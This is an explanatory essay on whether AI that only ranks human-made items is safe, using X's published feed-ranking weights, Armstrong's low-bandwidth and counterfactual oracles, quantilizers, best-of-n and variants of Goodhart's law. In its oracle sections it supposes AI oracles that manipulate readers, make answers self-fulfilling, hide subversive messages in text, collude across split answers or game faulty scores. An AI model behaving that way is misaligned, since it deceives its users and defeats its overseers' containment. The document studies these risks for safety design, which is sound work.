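# Does an AI that only ranks human-made items stay safe? Evidence from recommender feeds

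## What a selection-only system is and how a feed ranks posts

A selection-only system is a computer system that only selects or orders items it did not create. The items it can choose from are called its pool. It can rank an item anywhere in the order or leave it out, but it cannot edit items or add its own. A chatbot, by contrast, composes its answer piece by piece, so the answer can be any text, including text that no person has written or checked.

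Most selection-only systems in daily use are recommender systems, which Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* defines as software that helps users choose between a large number of items, usually by narrowing them down to a small set. The standard example is a social media feed, which determines which of other people's posts a user sees and in what order. A search engine does much the same with web pages, except that the user types a query first. If it also writes a summary above the results, that part of the page is not selection-only. An example closer to the concerns of AI safety is an AI that reads plans for repairing a dam, each written by a different engineer, and picks the one to carry out. The AI may understand dams far better than the engineers do, but it can only pick one of their plans.

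Designers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, and there is an old worry that a capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal very hard may reach it by a harmful route nobody foresaw. Some safety proposals try to block such routes by taking away the system's power to create. For instance, a low-bandwidth oracle would be an AI that can answer only by picking from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. Does taking away the power to create remove the danger?

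Feeds are the natural place to look for evidence because they have ranked human-made posts for billions of people over many years, toward goals that many critics think are wrong. Vendrov and Nixon described the effort to raise feed metrics as "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world", with thousands of engineers working on it. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommender systems was still weak and speculative.

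### From pool to feed

The large platforms rank posts in broadly similar ways. Meta says Facebook's system gathers every new post from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, drops the ones that break the rules, and uses thousands of signals to predict which of the rest will interest that user. Much more is public about X, because the company, then called Twitter, published a large part of its ranking code in March 2023. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt that version of the system to experiment on it.

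When a user opened the For You feed, the 2023 system first gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts. About half came from accounts the user followed. The rest came from other accounts, which the system found by modelling users' interests and interactions. A small model that needed little compute cut this list down. Then a larger neural network, the Heavy Ranker, used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate separate probabilities that the user would reply to each remaining post, repost it, like it, click through to the author's profile, watch its video or react negatively to it.

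A weighted sum turned those probabilities into one number:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action, and $S$ is the post's score. The feed shows posts from highest score to lowest. Filters remove posts that look unsafe or that the user has already seen, and another component mixes in advertisements.

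Li and Gao distinguish the formula's probabilities from its weights. The probabilities are forecasts, so they can be tested against data. The weights are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth, and what they should be can't be determined from data on user behaviour.

The ranker (the model that scores the pool and puts it in order) learns what makes a post appealing from records of how users engaged with earlier posts, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* in 2023. Nobody at the company wrote rules for this. Users train the ranker by reading and reacting to the posts they see.

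### Two posts under the 2023 weights

Twitter published the weights separately from the code because, as Narayanan pointed out, platforms adjust them often. The file had already changed once by the time he wrote. The software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces the list from Twitter's documentation of April 2023. The weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", had a weight of −74, and a report −369.

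In this invented example, two posts compete for a place in the same user's feed. One is a clear guide to filling in a tax form, and the other taunts the supporters of a rival football club. The example uses the model predictions below and omits every other action to keep the sum short.

| Action | 2023 weight | Guide: probability | Guide: points | Taunt: probability | Taunt: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
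| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 4% | 0.040 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Score | | | 0.201 | | 0.480 |

The taunt scores more than twice as high as the guide, although the user is five times as likely to like the guide. Its lead comes entirely from replies. If the predicted chance of negative feedback on the taunt rises by only 0.4 percentage points, from 0.5% to 0.9%, its score drops to 0.184 and the guide ranks first. The formula has no term for football, insults or the usefulness of tax advice.

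The formula adds its terms together, so a higher predicted chance of one action can make up for a lower chance of another at a fixed rate. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. A post could rise in the ranking on one kind of predicted reaction alone. Under the 2023 weights, a 1% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like.

### The code X published in 2026

X released a new codebase in January 2026. It still uses the weighted sum, but it has a new prediction model, which X says its engineers adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by the AI company xAI. The new model only estimates what users will do and writes nothing they see, so the feed is still a selection-only system.

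In August 2026 X added much of what had been missing, including the weights. This made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report discussed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker.

The most detailed walk-through of the August code is a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the main path through the repository with the help of AI. For each request, the system now gathers a few thousand candidate posts. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and the system multiplies each prediction by its own weight and adds up the results. It keeps fifty posts and shows the user 35. The other fifteen are spares, because a later visibility check will remove some posts.

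Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the main weights. The largest positive one, 20, is for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere. A reply, a quote and a share by direct message get 5 each, following the author gets 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004. The negative weights include −234 for a report, −58.8 for muting the author, −43.2 for "not interested" and −31.2 for blocking the author. Li and Gao also give 5 as the new weight for replies, down from 13.5.

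*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, and that the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. The widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong. Social Media Today made the same mistake when it described replies as worth around 5 points "per action". The size of a weight also reflects rarity as well as importance, because a rare action has a tiny predicted probability and needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

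With the same predictions, and with all the negative feedback counted as "not interested", the 2026 weights give the invented guide a score of 0.147 and the invented taunt 0.124, which reverses their order. When the author and the user follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, which makes it 20. If both posts came from such mutual contacts, the guide would score 0.297 and the taunt 1.024, so the order would reverse again. The example assumes identical posts and predictions in all three cases, so the changes in order come from the weights alone.

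The sum is not the final score. A post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its sum. A second post by the same author in one batch keeps 62.5%, a third keeps 43.75%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. The system may also move one post that few people have seen, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around fifteenth place. A last step balances score against variety so that near-duplicates do not crowd the feed. Most of these rules have little to do with what any user is likely to click.

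In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the older codebase as it stood after a large update in 2025. They found 13 points where working code depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. That count does not apply to the August 2026 release, which is a separate codebase and does include the weights. But Bekavac and Mayer also point out that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes, and this applies to any release of this kind.

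X also keeps changing its ranking. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced two changes, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether a user will read a post to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The article called the effect on feeds uncertain.

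### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement means the user actions that a platform records, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Platforms rank by engagement because they can measure it within seconds for every user. Their logs don't record whether someone learned anything from a post or later regretted the time spent on it. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people want from the system.

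It is not an empty proxy. Li and Gao compared posts from the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 46.4% of the engagement on posts that linked to credible sources and 33.0% on posts that linked to sources of low credibility. A heavy weight on replies thus carries some information about quality, which fits their view that replying takes more thought than tapping a button. (Composing an insult takes some effort too, and a predicted reply counts the same whatever its tone.)

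Vendrov and Nixon, by contrast, think the usual metrics correlate only weakly with what users care about. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) argues that ranking by predicted clicks, shares and likes favours whatever excites, surprises or provokes, so it only looks neutral. Viewing time seems the most doubtful signal. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed its apparent absence from Twitter's formula, arguing that people linger over trashy posts they would never share. By August 2026 the formula included it. Its weight per second is tiny, but 25 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to a post's score as a 20% chance of a like.

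A proxy can stop tracking the real goal once a system selects for it strongly, a tendency known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose that, across a whole pool of posts, those that draw more replies are better on average. A mild preference for them will then improve the feed. But a ranker that keeps 35 posts out of several thousand selects from the extreme high end, where some posts draw replies for reasons unrelated to quality. One contains a mistake that everybody rushes to correct. Another asks a question so unclearly that readers argue over what it means. Replies can therefore track quality across the pool but not at the top of the feed, even though the ranker only selects posts and writes none of them.

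People disagree about whether that makes a selection-only system dangerous. Some argue that selection is safe because people wrote every item, so the system can do no worse than the worst item already on the list. Others argue that selection is itself optimization, and that picking the top-scoring items from a large enough pool pushes towards a bad goal much as inventing new items would. A third group holds that the outcome depends on the objective, so the same ranker over the same posts can do harm or good depending on its weights. A fourth attributes the outcome to user demand and says that a feed mostly shows people what they would have looked for anyway.

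## The case that choosing from a human-made list is safe

The argument is that an AI that only selects from a list can do no worse than the worst item on it. This is most reassuring when people have checked every item and would accept any of them. They then don't need to understand how the AI works or predict how capable it will become, because the list stays the same either way.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based a design on this idea and called it a selective oracle. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. A selective oracle has to pick its answer from a small set that people fixed beforehand. In Armstrong's example, an investor lists 1,000 stocks and asks which will rise most over the coming year, and the oracle picks one. A year later the investor enters that stock's actual rank among the 1,000,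 and the oracle's objective is to minimize that number.

This means the designers don't have to define truth or accuracy for a machine. Armstrong still regarded the objective as unsafe, because picking good stocks is only one way to get a low number entered. The protection had to come from the short list and the physical set-up. The oracle would have no other way to communicate with the outside and couldn't ask clarifying questions, and its operators would reset it completely before the next question.

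### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed the idea into a more formal design, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it always produces the output that brings it the most reward, and that at least one output disastrous for people would bring it more reward than any safe one. An AI that can write anything will therefore write a disastrous output. They chose these worst-case assumptions because nobody knows how capable future systems will be, and a design that works in the hardest case should work in easier ones.

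Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a list of allowed answers, $L = \{l_1, l_2, \ldots, l_m\}$, that leaves out the disastrous output. The AI would still get more reward from that output, but it cannot produce it. The smallest useful list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing any message shorter than that. The AI then writes its own text instead of only selecting from a list, and its safety depends on how good the estimate is.

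The list supplies half of the question and the reward supplies the other half. If $L$ is a list of companies and the question is which stock will do best over the next week, one possible reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $o$ is the company the oracle names, $r(o)$ is that company's rank at the end of the week and $|L|$ is the number of companies. With 1,000 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the tenth best earns 0.991 and naming the worst earns 0. The designers can give the oracle this formula together with the list. They may not need to, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could infer what they are after. That would let people ask for things they can recognise but cannot define.

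### Answers that make themselves true

People read the oracle's answer and act on it, and what they do can change which answer is right. If investors trust the oracle, they buy the stock it names, and the price goes up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend two kinds of question. One is a question whose outcome does not depend on anyone knowing the answer. The other is a question they call top answer preserving, which satisfies

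$$\underset{o' \in L}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\big(R(o') \mid o = \varnothing\big) \;=\; \underset{o' \in L}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\big(R(o')\big)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a blank answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an expected value. The left side is the answer that would score highest if the oracle gave a blank answer instead. The right side is the answer that scores highest when people read it and react. The condition allows the answer to change prices, as long as the same answer scores highest in both cases.

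This made-up case has three companies. Being named adds 2 percentage points to a stock's rise in the middle columns and 10 in the last two.

| Company | Rise with no answer | Rise if named (+2) | Reward | Rise if named (+10) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 10% | 1 | 18% | 1 |
| B | 5% | 7% | 0.5 | 15% | 1 |
| C | 2% | 4% | 0 | 12% | 1 |

With the small effect, A is the only best answer, as it would be if the oracle said nothing. With the large effect, whichever company the oracle names comes first, so all three answers earn full reward and the formula no longer favours the strongest company. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions the worst ones to ask, because the oracle is then determining the outcome more than describing it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that grading oracles on predictive accuracy rewards any influence that makes the world easier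 to predict, even where no prediction fully makes itself come true.

If a question preserves the top answer, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as the paper's other design, the counterfactual oracle. A counterfactual oracle can write any answer, but it is rewarded only on the rare occasions when an automatic system hides its answer from everyone and checks it against what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit, so a company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what happens when nobody reads its answers. A low-bandwidth oracle learns from what happens after people read its answers, which makes them more useful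 but also allows self-fulfilling ones.

### Questions with no answer key

Stock picks can be judged by later prices, but grant decisions are harder to judge because the funders never see what the rejected projects would have achieved. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding two projects, the one the oracle picks and another drawn at random from the same list. The funders later compare the two, using entirely subjective judgment if they wish, and reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. Because the oracle can't influence the draw, it gets the highest average reward by picking the project the funders will rate highest.

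*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a variant with a million AI safety projects and a simpler reward. The oracle is rewarded if, after a year, the judges prefer its team to the random team. The two rewards can favour different projects. A project with a one-in-ten chance of a huge breakthrough may have the best expected margin over a random project, but it would usually lose the simpler contest, which favours a project that reliably does a little better than most.

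Picking one project from a list of a million takes only about 20 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. That is less than three typed letters take up on a computer. But no funder could check a million projects for safety, and a funded project affects the world much more than a three-letter message does. Armstrong's own low-risk example had far fewer options. It asked which of Armstrong's friends would cause the most surprise over the next fortnight, a choice that gave the AI "three bits or so of optimisation power".

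In *Contest*, Armstrong offered prize money for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. In one entry, "Consequentialist", the oracle picks a course of action from a list written by people, who carry it out and later judge how well it went. In "Bug Finder", the oracle picks from a list that pairs every location in a program with every type of bug. Experts then search the location it picks, and the reward depends on how serious a bug they find. In "Plan Criticism", the oracle picks one line of criticism of a plan for building safe AI. People spend a set time thinking about it and about another line chosen at random, then judge which was more worthwhile.

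*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the proposal for criticising plans, by a commenter called William_S, shared the low-bandwidth prize with Wei Dai's proposal for predicting crime.

Another entrant noticed a weakness in the comparison with a random project. People who know which project the oracle picked may work harder on it or judge it more kindly, and the oracle could exploit this. The entrant proposed that the oracle rank a long list of experiments, and that a program keep the ranking secret while drawing three of them at random. People run those three, experts rank the results, and the oracle scores only if its order matches theirs. This takes more work than asking for a single pick, but the oracle's ranking can't influence the experts' judgment.

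The contest entry that best shows what the restriction buys concerned films. The entrant would commission several screenplays meant to raise public support for research into extending human life, then have a low-bandwidth oracle rank them by expected impact. The sponsors could produce a film on the strength of that ranking and reward the oracle according to box-office receipts or a change in opinion polls. The same entrant had earlier suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the text of the finished work, and had seen the risk that the oracle would slip subversive messages into it. An oracle that only ranks scripts cannot do that, because human writers supplied every line. The entrant accepted that the film might be less effective as a result. (The ranking could still favour a script in which a human writer had hidden something nasty, so somebody has to read them all.)

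### A bound for lists that nobody can fully check

The designs so far require people to be sure that every item is safe. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published in 2016, requires less but gives a weaker guarantee. It starts from a base distribution, written $\gamma$, which might contain the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The system sorts these actions by its own score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one at random in proportion to its weight.

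Discarding the rest makes each remaining action more likely, but by a factor of at most $1/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and harm is never negative, then the expected harm of the quantilizer $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Taylor's finding that a system picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as one following the base distribution, and a system picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better within the same limit on harm.

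Suppose the AI that chooses among engineers' plans for repairing a dam has 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution, and one has a hidden flaw that would make the dam burst. A plan drawn at random has a 0.1% chance of being the flawed one. With $q$ at 10%, the AI draws from the 100 plans it scores highest. If the flawed plan is among them, the AI has a 1% chance of picking it, ten times the original risk. Otherwise the chance is zero. An AI that always takes its top-scoring plan would pick the flawed one every time if skipping an expensive step made that plan score highest.

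The bound holds no matter how badly the designers chose the score. But it keeps the risk low only if people are fairly safe to begin with, because it allows up to ten times the human risk.

A similar ceiling applies even to a system that always takes the top item, a method called best-of-n, but it is useful only when the list is short. The harm done by the chosen item cannot exceed the harm of all the items added together. So if people supply ten items, each with the usual expected harm of human work, the expected harm of the chosen item is at most ten times the usual level. For one place in Twitter's 2023 feed, chosen from roughly 1,500 candidates, the ceiling is roughly 1,500 times the average, which rules out very little.

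*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a further condition for the quantilizer's guarantee. Carey splits an action's true value into the score and whatever the score leaves out. If the score leaves out only harms, and these average no more than $k$ across the human demonstrations, then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus $k/q$.

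The guarantee weakens if the score also misses benefits. If $q$ is 10% and each action in the bottom 90% has an unrecorded benefit of up to $c$, those benefits can offset an extra harm of up to $9c$ per action in the top 10%. The overall average would stay the same, so the guarantee drops by $9c$. If the unrecorded benefits have no limit, there is no guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games in which the score rewarded the wrong thing. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when its real task was to move along without falling. Agents trained to maximise the faulty score exploited it in all three games, and quantilizers built from recordings of human play did better at the real task. The quantilizer drawing on the top 1% also clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than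 imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The tests were small, and they support the claim that quantilizing limits the damage from a bad score more strongly than the claim that it improves on what people already do.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Choosing from an existing list avoids part of that difficulty, because the engineers' plans are already a sample of human behaviour and nobody has to train a model to imitate engineers.

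### The conditions on the list and the reward

For the low-bandwidth oracle, the claim of safety comes with four conditions.

- Every item on the list is safe. Under the design's pessimistic assumptions, one disastrous item among 1,000 is much worse than a 0.1% risk, because the oracle will pick it whenever it earns the most reward.
- The list is short. This keeps checking feasible and limits how much the oracle can convey.
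- The reward covers one episode. The oracle answers, events unfold, it receives its reward and the episode ends, with nothing to gain from what happens later.
- The answer does not make itself true, or at least does not change which answer is best.

The third condition matters because checking items one at a time does not show that they are safe together, just as testing medicines singly can miss two that are dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about this for $L \times L$, the set of all pairs of answers from $L$. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which gives them 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. Nobody has approved the 1,024 combined messages, even though each half comes from the list of 32 safe ones.

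Splitting an answer between two oracles is safe if people can verify the first half, reward the oracle that gave it and shut that oracle down before asking for the second half. If people can judge the halves only together, both oracles may get more reward for a dangerous combination than for the right answer. A single oracle whose reward depends on a series of answers raises the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore favour questions that break into small parts, each of which people can check before going on to the next.

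MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One choice from the top 10% makes a given action at most 10 times more likely, but three such choices in a row can make a given sequence 1,000 times more likely.

A ranking contains many choices. Picking one screenplay out of ten conveys about 3 bits, while putting all ten in order conveys about 22, because ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders. The difference hardly matters if people only use the top item, but a feed's user scrolls through the posts in the ranker's order and comes back for more the next day.

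Armstrong and O'Rourke did not think that selection by itself makes a system harmless. They say that very weak manipulative oracles already exist, such as news aggregators, which they say manipulate users by delivering news that reinforces what those users already think. They make this remark in one sentence and offer no evidence for it. Such an aggregator need not write any of the news, but it draws on far more items than anyone has checked for safety, and it serves the same readers every day.

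## The case that choosing is itself optimization

Suppose one AI writes a thousand drafts of a speech and keeps the one it expects to draw the most applause. Another AI chooses the same way from a thousand drafts by human speechwriters. Both score every draft and keep only the top one, so picking the top item is a kind of search even when humans wrote the items. People who distrust selection-only systems start from this resemblance.

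Bits measure the strength of such a search. Picking an item from the top half of a pool takes one bit of selection, and picking one from the top quarter takes two. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the pool scores at least as high as the chosen item, the selection takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Picking the top post out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whether the score measures how useful posts are or how infuriating they are. Each doubling of the pool adds one more bit.

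### How much likelier best-of-n makes an item

Best-of-n is the standard version of this search for language models. The model writes $n$ answers to the same question, a reward model (a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer) scores them, and the user gets the top-scoring one. Although a language model wrote the answers, they are fixed by the time the reward model scores them, so the reward model does the same job as a ranker.

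An answer can win only if it turns up among the $n$ draws. If it has a chance $\pi$ of turning up in a single draw, its chance of turning up at least once in $n$ draws is at most $n\pi$. Best-of-n therefore makes no item more than $n$ times likelier than chance would. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that item $y$ wins, assuming no ties:

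$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. With 1,000 equally likely items and ten draws, the top item's chance of being chosen rises from 0.1% to 0.996%, just under the tenfold limit. The bottom item is chosen only if all ten draws land on it, which has a probability of $10^{-30}$.

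Tenfold is the most that any one item can gain. To describe the whole shift, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of each item's gain, weighted by how often the item now wins:

$$D = \sum_y \pi^{(n)}(y)\,\log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The right-hand side comes from replacing each item with its percentile $u$ in the score order. The highest percentile among $n$ random draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average logarithm of that density is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and $\mathbb{E}[\log u]$ is $-1/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the formula gives 5.9 in natural logarithms, or 8.5 bits. That is less than 10 bits because the best of 1,000 random draws often falls a little short of the top 0.1%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds a family of related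 divergences. At the extreme of that family, where only the largest gain counts, the bound is $\log n$, which is the $n$-fold limit again.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a source has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n soon finds the better one almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. When a source has many equally likely outputs, the divergence levels off once $n$ reaches roughly the number of outputs. So a short list does limit the search. A feed ranker is already at its limit, because it scores every candidate and always puts the top one first.

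Even a system that only approves or rejects answers can search this hard. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that draws answers one at a time until one scores above a threshold. If one answer in 1,000 passes, the procedure needs 1,000 draws on average and makes each passing answer exactly 1,000 times as likely as in a single draw, which amounts to about 10 bits of selection.

### What 526 bits can and cannot do

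Bits also measure how many different outputs a system can give, which is its capacity. A single yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A feed that picks 50 posts from 1,500 and puts them in order has 1,500 options for first place, 1,499 for second place and so on down to 1,451 for the last:

$$\log_2(1500 \times 1499 \times \cdots \times 1451) \approx 526 \text{ bits}$$

About 312 of those bits come from which posts appear and about 214 from their order. Together they hold as much information as 66 characters of computer text. Armstrong and O'Rourke used 5-bit messages to illustrate a safe length.

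But the amount of information a feed's order can carry doesn't measure how much the feed influences people. Most users wouldn't notice if the fortieth and forty-first posts changed places, so much of that capacity has no effect, while a single bit can determine whether a dam gets repaired. A ranker that sorts posts by a fixed formula also isn't using their order to send a message.

The number of outputs an AI can choose from matters most when it picks its output for the effect on the reader, as Armstrong and O'Rourke feared. Such an AI can steer towards no more futures than it has possible outputs, so a single yes-or-no answer gives it a choice of two. For an ordinary ranker, what the score favours matters more than how many orders are possible.

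### When the top post is worse than a random one

In this invented example, every post has a quality $q$ and a level of provocation $r$. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Readers benefit from quality and suffer from provocation, so a post's true value is $q - r$. The platform can measure only engagement, which is $q + 2r$, and it shows the post with the most engagement.

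Engagement has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, calculates that the largest of 1,000 standard normals averages 3.24, so the top post's engagement averages $3.24 \times 2.24 \approx 7.25$. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance in engagement and provocation for the rest, and the top post's expected engagement splits in the same proportion. Its expected quality is therefore $7.25/5 \approx 1.45$. The provocation term $2r$ contributes the other 5.80, so $r$ averages about 2.90. The top post's true value averages about −1.45, compared with 0 for a post drawn at random.

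Engagement has a correlation of 0.45 with quality, and the top post is better made than about nine posts in ten, so a platform that checked only quality would be satisfied. The damage comes from the other traits that ranking by engagement also selects for.

With a weight $w$ on provocation in place of 2, the expected value of the top post is

$$3.24 \times \frac{1 - w}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}$$

| Weight on provocation | Quality of top post | Provocation of top post | True value of top post |
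|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.29 | −2.29 | 4.58 |
| 0 | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.90 | −1.45 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 3.14 | −2.36 |

Selection helps whenever the weight is below 1, including at 0.5, where the platform still rewards something harmful. At 1, selection does no better than a random draw, and above 1 it does worse.

A bigger pool multiplies the expected value without changing its sign. Based on the values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference by the writer Gwern, the top post under a weight of 2 has an expected value of −0.69 in a pool of 10, −1.12 in a pool of 100 and −1.45 in a pool of 1,000. Searching 10 posts therefore does nearly half as much harm as searching 1,000.

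Real posts may not behave like this. Provocative posts might be better or worse written than average, and nobody has measured $r$ on this scale. The example also lacks the tipping point people usually have in mind when they cite Goodhart's law, because its score is wrong in the same way across the whole pool.

### The optimizer's curse and the variants of Goodhart's law

A milder problem appears even when errors are purely random. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three projects that are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. This happens because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the one with the largest upward error. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

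The curse weakens when the projects differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures in their original paper, which had understated the problem. When the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the analyst picks the right project 73% of the time. When they are two units apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the analyst is right 92% of the time.

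Disappointment doesn't always mean harm, because the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet if every estimate is equally noisy. Picking the highest estimate becomes a problem when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one option is known to be worth exactly 1, while ten others are worth 0 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The AI will pick one of the worthless options 82% of the time, because at least one of their estimates usually comes out above 1. Smith and Winkler suggest pulling estimates towards the average, and pulling noisier ones further. If the AI halves the ten noisy estimates, it picks the good option 79% of the time.

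*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail once someone selects for it. In the first, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise, so the winner is worse than its score suggests but still better than average. The optimizer's curse is closely related to this failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates won't be the best players, though they will probably beat a random group.

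In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches items so unusual that the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind, whose relationship with height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up. An example on a feed is a post that draws thousands of replies because it contains an obvious mistake. *Embedded Agency* compares the extremal kind to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate, since nothing in the ordinary range gives any warning.

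According to Manheim and Garrabrant, both of these need only selection, so they can occur in a pool that never changes. The other two need somebody to act. In causal Goodhart, the person using the proxy disturbs what it measures, as when a company builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy, for instance by writing posts designed to rank highly, which changes the pool.

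*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* calls regressional and extremal Goodhart failures mistakes of over-optimization that designers should be able to avoid. That seems right for regressional failures, where shrinking the estimates toward the average corrects much of the error. To avoid extremal failures, designers need to know where the score stops tracking the goal, and they rarely have much data from that range.

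### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

How strongly a system can select on a proxy before it stops being useful depends on how often its errors are enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, but human height does not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

Suppose a post's score is its quality plus an error, and quality follows a standard bell curve. If the error does too, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. Two large deviations are much more likely than one twice as large, so a very high score is good evidence of quality.

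Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so that the probability of a large error falls only as the inverse cube of its size. A quality of 0 with an error of 10 is then roughly 34,000 times more likely than a quality of 5 with an error of 5. The very top of such a ranking therefore consists mostly of ordinary posts with huge errors.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model, in which a measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest-scoring items, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Intuitively, some of the items just above the cutoff for the top group needed real quality to get there, while those far above it got there on error alone.

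X's formula partly limits this problem because it uses probabilities, which can't exceed 1. If it wrongly predicts that a user will reply to a post, the error can raise the post's score only so far. A ranker that counted raw replies would have no such limit. But even a limited error can determine which posts reach the top of a feed if it affects a few posts and not the rest.
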